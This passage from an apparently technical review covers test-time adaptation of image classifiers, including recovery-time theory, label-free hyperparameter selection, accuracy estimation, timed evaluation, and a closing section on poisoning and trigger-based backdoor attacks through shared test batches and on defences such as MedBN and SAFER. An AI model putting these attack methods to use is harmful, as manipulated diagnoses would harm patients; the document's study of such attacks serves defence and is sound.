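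*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* measured the effect in the zoom-blur experiment described earlier, where five runs of DeYO differed only in their random seed. Final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, while accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The runs moved the weights about equally far from the source model, but in different directions, so distance from the source would not have identified the best run either.

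The proposed remedy adapts several copies of the normalisation weights at once and averages their predictions. A penalty discourages the copies from becoming too similar, for example by making them respond differently to small changes in the image. In one test at severity 5 with a group-normalised ResNet-50, DeYO had 41.7% accuracy. Averaging copies without a penalty left this unchanged, while adding the penalty on similar responses raised it to 43.3%.

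More than half of that gain came from fog, where accuracy rose from 1.0% to 15.8%, still less than half of the unadapted model's 33.6%. Averaging reduces the risk of relying on one bad run, but it doesn't identify the good runs, and if most copies collapse, their average will be poor too.

### How long recovery takes

An update based on unlabelled images helps only if lowering the proxy loss also lowers the true loss. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, state this as a condition on the gradients of the proxy loss ψ and the true loss ℓ:

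∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ α ‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

A small gradient step of size η on the proxy loss ψ changes the true loss ℓ by about −η ∇ψ · ∇ℓ, so the step reduces the true loss when ∇ψ · ∇ℓ is positive. The condition requires this product to be at least α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ, where the alignment α measures how strongly the proxy gradient points in a useful direction and the bias ζ allows for systematic error. Far from the minimum of the true loss, ‖∇ℓ‖² is large and the first term dominates. Once ‖∇ℓ‖² falls below ζ/α, this lower bound is negative and the condition no longer guarantees improvement.

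The bias therefore creates an error floor that more images or updates cannot remove. Even the weights with the lowest proxy loss can have a true loss up to ζ/(2αc) above that of the best nearby weights, where c measures how sharply the true loss rises away from its minimum. With α = 0.2, ζ = 0.01 and c = 1, this gap can be as large as 0.025.

Zhou and colleagues then ask how many updates a model needs after a shift. Their target is the true loss at the weights that minimise the proxy loss near the starting point. The recovery time τ is the number of updates after which, at every later step, the model exceeds this target by more than ε with a probability of at most δ. Leaving out constants, any algorithm that sees only noisy proxy gradients needs at least

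C / [B α (√(ζ + 2αε) + √ζ)²]

updates, and ordinary gradient descent needs at most

C / (B α² ε) · log((Δ + ε)/ε)

Here B is the batch size, C is a factor for correlation between images (1 if they are independent), and Δ limits the size of the shift. When ζ is zero, the lower bound becomes C/(2Bα²ε), so the two bounds agree except for the logarithm. A better optimiser could therefore speed up recovery only slightly. Substantially faster recovery would require a proxy that matches the true loss better, some labels, or stronger assumptions.

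Simulations with a single parameter followed these formulas. With batches of 16, recovery took 322 updates at an alignment of 0.05, 77 at 0.1, 19 at 0.2 and 4 at 0.5, so halving the alignment roughly quadruples the number of updates. With the alignment fixed at 0.2, recovery took 324 updates with single images and 6 with batches of 64, but the total number of images stayed between about 300 and 400.

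The upper bound holds only if ζ/(αc) ≤ εδ/2. With the values above and a 10% chance of failure, ε would have to be at least 1. This guarantee would be worthless, since a two-class model that always answers 50/50 has a cross-entropy loss of only 0.69. Zhou's group conclude that no algorithm can guarantee recovery when the condition fails, but their proof shows only that the upper bound no longer applies. Their lower bound gets smaller as ζ increases.

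Correlated images carry less information. Suppose that knowing the stream so far can change the probability of any event i steps later by at most ϱ^i. The correlation factor is then

C = 1 + 4√ϱ / (1 − √ϱ)

and a batch of B images is worth at least B/C independent ones. With a decay parameter ϱ of 0.25, C is 5, so a batch of 64 may be worth only about 13. With ϱ = 0.81, C is 37, and the same batch may be worth fewer than two.

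Correlation can do more than add noise, however. Zhou and colleagues ran Tent on ImageNet-C and used the true labels to measure the alignment between entropy and the true loss. They varied how strongly images of the same class arrived together:

| Correlation | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy (points) | Corruptions improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.171 | +14.7 | 15 of 15 |
| Weak | +0.157 | +13.7 | 15 of 15 |
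| Moderate | +0.090 | +3.6 | 12 of 15 |
| Strong | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 of 15 |

In the strongest case, lowering the entropy tended to raise the true loss. The formulas treat α and C as separate quantities and assume that each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Batches from a run of healthy patients do not, so the effective batch size of 13 may be too optimistic for such a stream.

In these tests, the sign of the alignment matched whether Tent succeeded, but its size did not reliably predict how much Tent helped across datasets. CIFAR-100-C had an alignment of 0.705 and gained 14.1 points, while CIFAR-10-C had an alignment of only 0.066 and gained 23.0. This may be because Tent also re-estimates batch statistics, an effect the gradients do not measure. In the original experiments, that re-estimation accounted for most of Tent's improvement on CIFAR-10-C.

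The theory also defines recovery relative to the proxy loss, so a model that classifies everyone as ill would count as fully recovered if it minimised that loss. Zhou and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the alignment condition holds near the source weights and that the adapted weights stay there. Tent's collapses show that real models can violate these assumptions.

For a whole stream of T updates with K abrupt shifts, the share of time that the model spends above its error target is at most

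δ + (K + 1)τ/T

Suppose recovery takes 20 updates and δ is 5%. Over 1,000 updates with four shifts, the bound is 5% + 100/1,000 = 15%. With 24 shifts, it is 55%. Zhou's group approximates gradual change with a series of small steps. Finer steps follow the stream more closely but add more recoveries to the bound, while coarser steps require a looser error target. A model used with a hospital scanner that is recalibrated twice a year would have plenty of time to recover between shifts, but a model in a car that drives in and out of tunnels might not.

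### What a deployer can check without labels

Niu and colleagues note in their survey that theoretical guarantees for test-time adaptation cover only particular objectives, updates and streams. For example, self-training has an error bound when conditions change in small steps. Wang and Wibisono describe a related result in which a classifier can follow such steps to a distribution very different from the original, given unlimited unlabelled data at each step. A hospital that switches scanners overnight can't adapt in small steps because it has no intermediate images to learn from.

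A deployer can check some of the assumptions behind these results, but not the most important ones.

| Assumption | What the unlabelled stream can show |
|---|---|
| Batches contain enough independent images | Batch size exactly, and correlation roughly, from runs of similar predictions |
| Conditions change slowly | How fast the inputs change, but not whether their labels do |
| New images lie within the range of the source data | Some evidence, if source statistics are available |
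| Only class frequencies have changed | Can disprove this, given labelled source examples, but cannot confirm it |
| Only the inputs have changed, and labels mean the same | Nothing, because any stream of images fits |
| The proxy loss is aligned with the true loss | Nothing direct, because measuring alignment takes labels |

The check for label shift works because, if only the class frequencies have changed, the distribution of new images must be a mixture of the old healthy and diseased distributions. In the model with a single feature, peaks at −1 and 3 cannot come from mixing peaks at −2 and 2, so they rule out pure label shift. Unequal peaks at −2 and 2 fit label shift, but they also fit a covariate shift in which the peaks changed size and each feature value still implies the same probability of disease.

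Input order is the easiest problem to deal with, because the deployer can change it as well as measure it. If results can wait until evening, the hospital can collect the day's X-rays and shuffle them before adapting. This makes the images within each batch more varied, but it does not help if nearly all the patients that day were healthy. Shuffling is not an option in a car, where predictions cannot wait.

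For the remaining assumptions, even a few labels are more useful than many unlabelled images. In the single-feature example, the operator could not tell from the mean whether to recentre. Among 200 confirmed diagnoses, the old threshold would produce about 16 errors and the new one about 5 if the scanner had shifted, compared with about 5 and 24 if the class frequencies had changed. The hospital could then tell which threshold to use without knowing what had caused the change.

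## Choosing a method and its settings without labels

Researchers often use test labels to choose every setting of an adaptation method, from its learning rate to its reset rule. A hospital without labels cannot do this, so it may not get the reported accuracy. According to *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, tuning on test labels has made progress in domain adaptation look greater than it is.

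### How much depends on the settings

In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that 11 methods had between one and six settings each. They varied two of Tent's settings on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, and the table gives some of the resulting accuracies in per cent.

| Learning rate | 1 update per batch | 3 updates | 5 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
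| 0.001 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| 0.005 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| 0.05 | 26.7 | 16.9 | 19.4 |

More updates help at the two lowest learning rates but ruin the model at 0.005, so an operator can't tune the learning rate and the number of updates separately. The best reset rule also depends on the method. Across CIFAR-10-C, resetting after every batch raised Tent's error from 21.7% to 26.9% but lowered MEMO's from 85.2% to 38.1%.

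Tuning one batch at a time does not work, even with labels. When Zhao and colleagues used the true labels to pick the best number of updates for each batch, accuracy rose over the first few batches and then dropped quickly. The weights that suit one batch best can be a poor starting point for the next.

The benefit of adaptation also depends on the source model. Across versions of a ResNet-26 saved at different stages of training, accuracy after adaptation closely followed accuracy before it, and SHOT made some of the weakest versions worse. Networks trained with strong image augmentation reached the highest final accuracy but gained less from adaptation. A gain measured on an ordinary network may therefore overstate the gain on a more robust one.

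### Five substitutes for test labels

One way to avoid test labels is to tune on a different dataset. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) proposed choosing settings on the spare corruptions of ImageNet-C and keeping them for other datasets. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared five ways to choose settings without test labels:

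- highest accuracy on labelled source images after adaptation;
- highest accuracy on another benchmark;
- lowest entropy on the test stream;
- most consistent predictions when the images are slightly altered;
- highest neighbourhood density, which measures how closely images with similar predictions cluster in feature space.

The experiments used at least eight combinations of settings for each method and processed images in batches of ten. The datasets were CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-C, DomainNet-126, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of ImageNet objects. The table shows average accuracy in per cent; the unadapted models averaged 44.2%. AdaContrast and RMT train the network to give altered copies of an image similar features. LAME, the seventh method tested, has no learning rate to tune.

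| Method | All test labels | 100 test labels | Source accuracy | Other benchmark | Consistency | Density | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 51.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| EATA | 50.9 | 49.5 | 47.3 | 46.2 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 13.5 |
| SAR | 49.0 | 48.3 | 46.4 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 46.1 | 26.0 |
| MEMO | 48.9 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.7 | 48.3 | 47.3 |
| RMT, source-free | 48.9 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 47.4 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 45.8 |
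| Tent | 48.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 16.4 |

EATA gained 6.7 points over the unadapted models when its settings were chosen with test labels, but at most 3.1 points when they were chosen with any of five substitutes for those labels. It was well ahead of Tent with test labels, but fell behind it under four of the substitutes. MEMO rose from fourth place to first or second under all five, probably because its resets keep errors from accumulating. But it took 47,344 seconds on ImageNet-C, compared with 1,256 for Tent.

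Choosing settings by entropy failed badly for Tent, EATA and SAR, which already minimise entropy and can collapse. Cygert and colleagues therefore suggest using a criterion that the method does not optimise. They suggest consistency for these three methods and density for AdaContrast, RMT and MEMO. They found these pairings from labelled results on the same datasets, so the pairings need testing on others.

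Choosing settings by density fails on longer streams. On an ImageNet-R stream repeated ten times, AdaContrast had 7.4% accuracy with settings chosen this way, compared with 36.8% with its best settings. Tuning on another benchmark has the same weakness. On a CIFAR-100-C stream repeated ten times, Tent had 28.7% accuracy with settings tuned on another benchmark, compared with 60.4% with its best settings.

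They attribute this to good and bad settings often getting nearly the same score. In plots of accuracy against consistency, for example, runs close to the best lay near much worse ones, so a slight change in the score can change which run looks best. Source accuracy clearly separated the failed runs but usually did not identify the best one.

### Estimating accuracy without test labels

If the hospital could estimate accuracy, it could compare methods directly. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates the accuracy of a single model as it adapts. It classifies each batch once normally and ten times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network's features, and bases its error estimate on the share of predictions that change.

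Suppose 80% of the dropout copies classify an X-ray as diseased, and 80% of such X-rays are diseased. Two random copies then disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and one random copy is wrong with the same probability. This equality depends on the assumptions that the dropout copies behave like independently trained models and that the share of copies choosing a class matches how often that class is correct.

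A collapsed model violates the second assumption because its copies all agree on the same wrong class. AETTA therefore raises the estimate when the predictions are unevenly spread over the classes:

estimated error = disagreement × (E_max / E)³

Here E is the entropy of the average prediction for the batch, and E_max is its value if all classes were equally common. This correction can mislead a hospital where only 10% of patients are ill. Even if the average prediction matches this rate exactly, the correction multiplies the disagreement by 9.7, so 5% disagreement becomes an estimated error of 48%.

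Lee and colleagues tested AETTA with six adaptation methods on streams of changing corruptions. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 5.7 on CIFAR-100-C and 9.2 on ImageNet-C. Using the model's average confidence as the estimate gave errors of 15.3, 40.7 and 19.7 points.

AETTA also uses its accuracy estimates to decide when to reset a model. It restores the source weights if the last five estimates are lower than the five before, or if an estimate falls below a fixed threshold. Resetting this way raised accuracy by 11.7 points on average, compared with 8.7 for resetting exactly when the corruption changed. Nearly all of the gain came from Tent and EATA, which improved by 37 and 49 points. SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA each lost 5 to 6 points, so the rule suits methods prone to collapse.

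Agreement-on-the-line compares several models instead of dropout copies. Under many shifts, models that are more accurate on source data are also more accurate on shifted data, and the points lie on a straight line after a probit transformation (the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ). The rate at which pairs of models agree often follows the same line. Since measuring agreement takes no labels, the operator can fit the line to agreement rates and then use it for accuracy:

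Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

If the fitted slope a is 0.7 and the intercept b is −0.3, a model with 95% source accuracy should have about 80% accuracy on the shifted data. The operator needs a labelled source sample to measure the source accuracy.

Without adaptation, source accuracy is a poor predictor of shifted accuracy under some shifts. On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, it explained only 39% of the variation in shifted accuracy. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that source accuracy explained almost all of the variation after Tent had adapted the models. The average error of the estimates of shifted accuracy fell from 12.0% to 2.3%.

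A partial explanation comes from a simple model with Gaussian classes and linear classifiers, in which the line is exact if the shift only rescales the class means and covariances. Adaptation brought the networks' features close to this condition, with the means and covariances pointing in almost the same directions for source and shifted images.

Copies of a model adapted with different settings also tend to lie on one line, so the method can help choose settings. On CIFAR-10-C, Kim and colleagues selected settings with accuracy within one point of the best. Choosing settings may be harder on larger datasets. In Cygert's tests, choosing EATA's settings by source accuracy alone lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-100-C and 7.1 points on ImageNet-C.

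AETTA and agreement-on-the-line both require the operator to run a method before judging it. *MORPHEUS* (Danilowski, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) predicts each method's accuracy in advance, from a single pass of the source model over the new images. The predictor is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its input is either the average entropy or five measures of feature geometry, such as the distance between each class's average features and its weights in the final layer. *MORPHEUS* computes the class averages from pseudo-labels.

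To train the random forest, someone must first run all the methods on other shifts and measure their accuracy with labels. Danilowski and colleagues trained it on five ImageNet-C corruptions and tested it on the other ten, then repeated this with different splits. Choosing by entropy gave 65.1% accuracy and choosing by geometry gave 64.1%, while always using SPA, the best single method, gave 65.2%. MORPHEUS therefore did not beat a fixed choice, though a deployer might not know in advance which method is best. Geometry predicted accuracy better than entropy but led to worse choices, because choosing well only requires identifying the best method. MORPHEUS also ignores the order of the images, and Jhawar and Wang found that this order can change which choice is best.

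| Estimate | Models needed | Labelled data needed | Available before adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AETTA | One, with dropout | None | No |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Several, or several adapted copies | Source sample | No |
| MORPHEUS | One | Examples of other shifts | Yes |

AETTA is the only one of the three that a hospital could use if it had only the model and the test stream. Its correction assumes that the classes are about equally common.

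### When answers have to arrive in time

Most comparisons let a method finish adapting before the next batch arrives. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* instead streams images at a constant speed, so slower methods have fewer images to adapt on. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) extends this idea with three utility measures, all based on time in milliseconds.

Discrete utility is for streams that cannot be paused, such as video from a security camera. Batches arrive at fixed intervals, and the system loses any that arrive while it is busy. The utility is the share of batches processed multiplied by the accuracy on them.

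Continuous utility is for interactive use, where a late answer is worth less but not worthless. Each answer's accuracy is multiplied by

1 / (1 + d/(T − λ))

where λ is the normal response time, d is the extra delay, and T is the total wait at which an answer loses half its value.

Amortised utility is for devices with a fixed budget of extra computing time, such as a drone on battery power. The method adapts the model until the budget runs out, then keeps it frozen for the remaining images. The utility is the average accuracy over both phases.

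ETA shows how much these measures can change a result. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, with a ResNet-50 and batches of 64, it reached 48.4% accuracy without time limits. On a desktop graphics card, the unadapted model took about 39 ms per batch, while ETA took 97.7 ms, including 56.6 ms for updates after each prediction.

- With a new batch every 39.9 ms, ETA could process only 41% of them. Its accuracy on those was 45.6%, which gives a discrete utility of 18.7%.
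- With T = 50 ms and λ = 39.9 ms, the extra delay of about 58 ms reduced the value of each answer to 15%. The continuous utility was 7.2%.
- With a budget of one second, ETA could adapt on only about 2% of the batches. The frozen model then had 0.1% accuracy, so the amortised utility was 0.9%.

The last result depends on how the method handles normalisation statistics. Most of the gradient methods had statistics from too few batches when they were frozen. SHOT-IM, a version of SHOT that kept the source statistics, still had 32.2% accuracy after freezing.

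The table compares several methods under the same strict limits. All values except the times are in per cent.

| Method | Time per batch | Accuracy | Discrete | Continuous | Amortised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 ms | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| NEO | 38.8 ms | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 41.1 ms | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9 | 16.6 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
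| ETA | 97.7 ms | 48.4 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Sreeram and colleagues tested 16 time limits on each of the 15 corruptions. CMF, a gradient method, was the most accurate on ten corruptions without time limits, but had the highest utility in only 29 of the 240 timed tests. ETA was never the most accurate, but had the highest utility in 103 timed tests, mostly under moderate limits. When the time between batches was four times as long, the discrete ranking was almost the same as the ordinary accuracy ranking.

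The results also depend on the hardware and the model. With ViT-B/16, NEO won 81 of 225 timed tests, but it was never the most accurate method when time was unlimited.

An extra 58 ms does not matter to a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day. But Tempora starts timing when a full batch arrives, so it leaves out the almost eight hours this hospital would need to collect 64 images. If a method needs the whole batch before it can predict, the first patient waits all that time.

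### Decisions before and after the first labels

A deployer that has no labels yet can time each method on its own hardware and rule out those that are too slow. It can also favor methods with few settings to tune. Murphy and colleagues describe NEO as having no hyperparameters. In the Tempora tests, NEO improved a ResNet-50 by four points, even though its zero-mean assumption fails there.

A hospital with labelled images from its old scanner could also add artificial noise, blur and contrast changes to them, then test each candidate on a stream of these images as long and as unevenly ordered as its own. A method that collapses in this test is a poor choice, but one that passes may still fail on the new scanner. Some choices cannot be settled from unlabelled images at all.

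A hundred labels from the new scanner would help considerably. In Cygert's experiments, settings chosen using 100 randomly selected test labels usually came within one point of the best settings' accuracy. The labels helped mainly by ruling out bad settings. On ImageNet-C, EATA's accuracy was 14.6% with settings from another benchmark, 32.3% with settings chosen using 100 labels, and 36.0% with the best settings.

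A hundred labels are too few to reliably distinguish versions with similar accuracy. Suppose two versions of the X-ray classifier disagree on ten of 100 labelled images, and exactly one is right each time. If the better version is right in 70% of such disagreements, it is four points more accurate overall, and the hospital will pick the wrong version about 10% of the time. If it is right in only 55%, it is one point more accurate, and the hospital will pick the wrong version about 38% of the time. Rare diseases make the choice harder still, because if 10% of patients are ill, 100 random X-rays will include only about ten diseased ones.

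Active test-time adaptation also uses labels to update the model. The software selects images during use, often those the model is least sure about, and an expert labels them. These labels may be more useful for training than labels for randomly chosen images, but they give a biased estimate of accuracy because the selected images are unusually difficult. A hospital that also wants to compare methods should therefore have a radiologist label a separate random sample.

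## Hostile inputs and hidden backdoors

A fixed classifier processes each X-ray separately, so nobody can change one patient's result by uploading a different image. Most adapting models lose this protection. Suppose several hospitals send images to a shared service that adapts to each batch. Every image affects the batch statistics and possibly the weights, so an image from one hospital can change a patient's diagnosis at another. A malicious user can exploit this without altering that patient's X-ray. Methods that adapt to one image at a time and then reset, as MEMO commonly does, avoid the problem because no changes carry over from one image to the next.

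The danger depends on what the attacker knows about the model and the other images, how much of the stream they supply, and whether they want to cause errors in general or one particular error.

### Attacks through the test stream

The first studies assumed a powerful attacker. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) assumed the attacker knows the model's current weights and can see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. In batches of 200 ImageNet-C images at severity 3, five malicious images made Tent give a chosen image a chosen wrong label in 76% of attempts, and ten did so in 99%. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack needed 40 malicious images to reach 84%. The attacker did not have to know which adaptation method the service used. When the attacker instead tried to increase errors across the batch, 20 malicious images raised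 Tent's error on the other ImageNet-C images from 45% to 75%.

In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who can only submit images and cannot see the model's weights or predictions, but knows what kind of data it was trained on. Ten malicious images reduced the accuracy of a model with test-time training from 76.20% to 41.83%. When malicious images made up a tenth of the stream, accuracy fell by only about six points.

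Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that such tests overstate the danger because users of a cloud service cannot normally see each other's images or the current weights. They also objected that Cong's attack submits all its images before adaptation begins, which is unlikely in a busy service. In their own tests, the attacker knows the original weights, for example because the model is public, and must mix malicious images into the ordinary stream. The table shows the error on honest users' images in per cent, for CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 without resets. The unadapted model's error was 43.8%.

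| Method | No attack | Wu's attack, without the insider's access | Most damaging of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 19.1 |

Without the insider's access, Wu's attack did little harm to most methods. But an attack designed for these conditions made Tent perform much worse than no adaptation. CoTTA and ROID lost less than three points on CIFAR-10-C and about six on ImageNet-C. Su and colleagues attribute such resistance to averaging the weights over time, using altered copies of each image, filtering out uncertain predictions and randomly restoring source weights.

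Keeping the current weights secret gave little protection. An attacker could train a copy of the model on the service's predictions for the attacker's own images. One attack on Tent caused 54.1% error when it used such a copy and 56.8% when it used the real weights.

*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, May 2026) describes a more selective attack. The attacker wants the model to give one particular label to any image that contains a trigger, such as a small patch or a faint wave pattern, and to behave normally otherwise. The attacker knows the original weights but not the adaptation method, and cannot see other users' images. The malicious images must be in the same batch as the images that contain the trigger.

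With the wave pattern as the trigger, the attack on Tent succeeded in 89.6% of cases on CIFAR-10-C and 96.8% on ImageNet-C. Without the malicious images, the same trigger produced the attacker's label in less than 3% of cases. The mix of predicted classes hardly changed, so an operator who watches only class frequencies would probably miss the attack. It may be better to monitor how much predictions change across altered copies of an image. Nguyen and Nguyen's method includes a term meant to keep the attack inconspicuous, but the term did not reduce this change, which measured 20.2 with it and 20.1 without it.

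### Defences for adapting models

Batch statistics are an easy target because one extreme value can move a mean as far as the attacker likes. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, therefore replace the mean with the median. For the values z of a feature in a batch, their layer computes

η = median(z)

ρ² = mean((z − η)²)

and uses η and ρ in place of the mean and standard deviation. They proved that the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious.

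Suppose a feature of the X-ray classifier has the values 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 in a batch of five, and the patient with 2.8 is ill. Normalising gives this patient +1.4, clearly on the diseased side. If an attacker replaces the 1.6 with 20, the mean rises from 2.0 to 5.7 and the patient's normalised value falls to −0.4, on the healthy side. The median rises only to 2.4, so MedBN keeps the patient on the diseased side, but only at +0.05, because ρ² is still a mean and the extreme value inflates it. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which defended strongly but reduced accuracy substantially.

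MedBN was tested against an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the batch. With re-estimated statistics alone, the attacker used 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 from CIFAR-10-C to cause a chosen error in 83.9% of attempts. MedBN reduced this to 19.2%, while the error rate without an attack rose only from 14.9% to 15.2%. On ImageNet-C, with 20 malicious images, MedBN reduced the attack's success rate from 97.8% to 0.4%, but the error rate without an attack rose from 66.6% to 69.6%.

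These results may overstate MedBN's protection. An attacker usually improves a malicious image by following gradients, and the median has a gradient of zero for every value except the middle one. An attack on MedBN can therefore fail because the search gets stuck, even if harmful images exist. When Nguyen and Nguyen prepared their images on a model with ordinary batch normalisation and then used them against MedBN, about 80% of the attacks succeeded.

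Filters that discard uncertain predictions, like EATA's, can also miss malicious images, which Park and colleagues found tend to produce confident predictions and small gradients. In batches where 20% of the images were malicious, at least 15% of those left after filtering were malicious too. SAR's protection against large gradients does not help much because the malicious images' gradients tend to be small. On CIFAR-10-C with the wave pattern, the trigger attack succeeded in over 90% of cases against both EATA and SAR.

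Slower updates are a better defence. Against CoTTA, which averages weights over time, the trigger attack succeeded in only about 13% of cases, but this rose to 41% when the attacker also blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images. The attack was not optimised against weight averaging, so one that was might succeed more often.

Giving the stored batch statistics more weight also helps, since the attacker cannot change them. Wu and colleagues gave them 60% of the weight and started from an adversarially trained model, one whose training included images altered to fool it. With 20 malicious images in 200, the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C fell to about 20%, with little loss of accuracy on corrupted images. A hospital can change the weighting itself, but the vendor would have to supply the adversarially trained model.

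*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, June 2026) presents SAFER, a method meant to make each prediction more reliable before it affects an update. SAFER makes four altered copies of each image, all with some smoothing or frequency filtering, which tends to weaken an attacker's changes. It measures how strongly the features of each version correlate with those of the others and discards the version that agrees least. It then averages the remaining predictions, giving more weight to versions with higher agreement. This average is both the final answer and the prediction from which Tent computes its update.

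They tested SAFER with a different kind of attack, in which the malicious images are altered so that the model misclassifies the images themselves. The attacker prepares them on a separate model and cannot see the deployed one. The table shows percentage accuracy over all images on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

| Method | No images attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
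|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.4 | 53.1 | 27.8 |
| Tent with MedBN | 83.8 | – | 25.0 |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| Tent with a plain average of the versions | 84.3 | 80.4 | 76.8 |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |

MedBN does not help here, as expected when every image is malicious. SAFER does best, but JPEG compression provides most of that benefit with one version of each image instead of five. SAFER can also reduce accuracy more on other data. Without an attack, it lowered Tent's accuracy from 56.4% to 51.2% on the art images of OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects. Koziak and Guo report that SAFER's protection collapses against an attacker who accounts for its random alterations.

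A hospital can also limit who contributes to the stream. If it runs its own copy of the model and adapts only to images from its own scanner, an attacker would first have to get images into the hospital's system. On a shared service, the provider could keep separate adapted weights and batches for each customer. Each customer's model would then adapt to fewer images, but one customer could no longer affect another's results.

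### Adaptive defences against adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes chosen to cause a wrong prediction, can also fool fixed models. Some researchers have tried adaptation as a defence, optimising the image or the model for each input before making the prediction. Many of these defences looked effective until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine such defences on image classifiers, assuming that the attacker knows both the model and the defence. The table gives percentage accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images for five of the nine. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. "Model alone" means the same model without the adaptive defence.

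| Defence | Computing time | Originally reported | Re-evaluated | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer designed to be stable | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Optimises the image with a hand-designed loss | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Cleans the image with a generative model | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Optimises the image with a self-supervised loss and extra images | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
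| Optimises the image with a self-supervised loss | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

Four of the nine defenses made the model less robust than it was alone. Cleaning the inputs with a generative model helped considerably, but the result was still much less robust than a good adversarially trained model and took 176 times the computing time.

The original tests went wrong partly because repeated optimisation makes gradients hard to compute. A standard attack then misses images that would fool the model, so the defence appears stronger than it is. The test of the defence with the stable layer also had a simpler error. It reused adversarial images made for the model without that layer, but the attack software returned the original image whenever an attack failed, so many of the images were clean. Accuracy on these images was 60.9%, but it fell to 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used an attack that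 always altered the image.

Research since 2025 has focused on CLIP, and the reported gains are much larger. ATAC (Su and Balogh, 2025) flips and rotates each image to make five altered copies and records how each change moves CLIP's embedding. These movements tend to point in different directions for clean images and in similar directions for adversarial ones. If their agreement exceeds a threshold, ATAC uses the average movement to correct the embedding. Across 13 datasets, ATAC raised CLIP's accuracy on adversarial images from 0.1% to 80.9%. R-TPT, a version of test-time prompt tuning designed to resist attacks, reached 33.1% and took about 50 times as long as ATAC.

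ATAC's result is suspiciously good, because CLIP's accuracy on the same images without any attack was only 62.6%. On photographs of aircraft, ATAC reached 50.0% under attack, while CLIP reached 20.1% on clean images. A defence that only undid the attack could not beat the unattacked model. The attack probably reveals the correct class, because it uses the true label to push the embedding away from that class, and a method that detects the direction of the push can identify the class. Su and Balogh acknowledge that ATAC exploits a flaw in this kind of attack. They report that ATAC still outperforms other defences when they remove the flaw, and that it keeps some robustness against attacks designed to defeat it.

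Another difficulty is that the operator doesn't know how strong an attack will be. A small correction fails against a strong attack, while a large one damages images that needed little or no correction. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, estimate the required strength by adding weak noise and then strong noise to the image. If the embedding moves by d_weak and d_strong, they compute

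r = (d_strong − d_weak) / d_weak

The embeddings of adversarial images often move little under weak noise but a lot under strong noise, so r tends to rise with the strength of the attack. For example, r is 0.5 for a clean X-ray whose embedding moves by 0.2 under weak noise and 0.3 under strong noise, and 2 for an attacked one whose embedding moves by 0.1 and 0.3. The software then makes noisy copies of the image with a noise level of 0.03 + 0.042r, which is 0.051 for the clean image and 0.114 for the attacked one. It averages the embeddings of these copies and moves the original embedding towards that average and past it. If a separate check suggests that the image is clean, the software leaves the original embedding unchanged.

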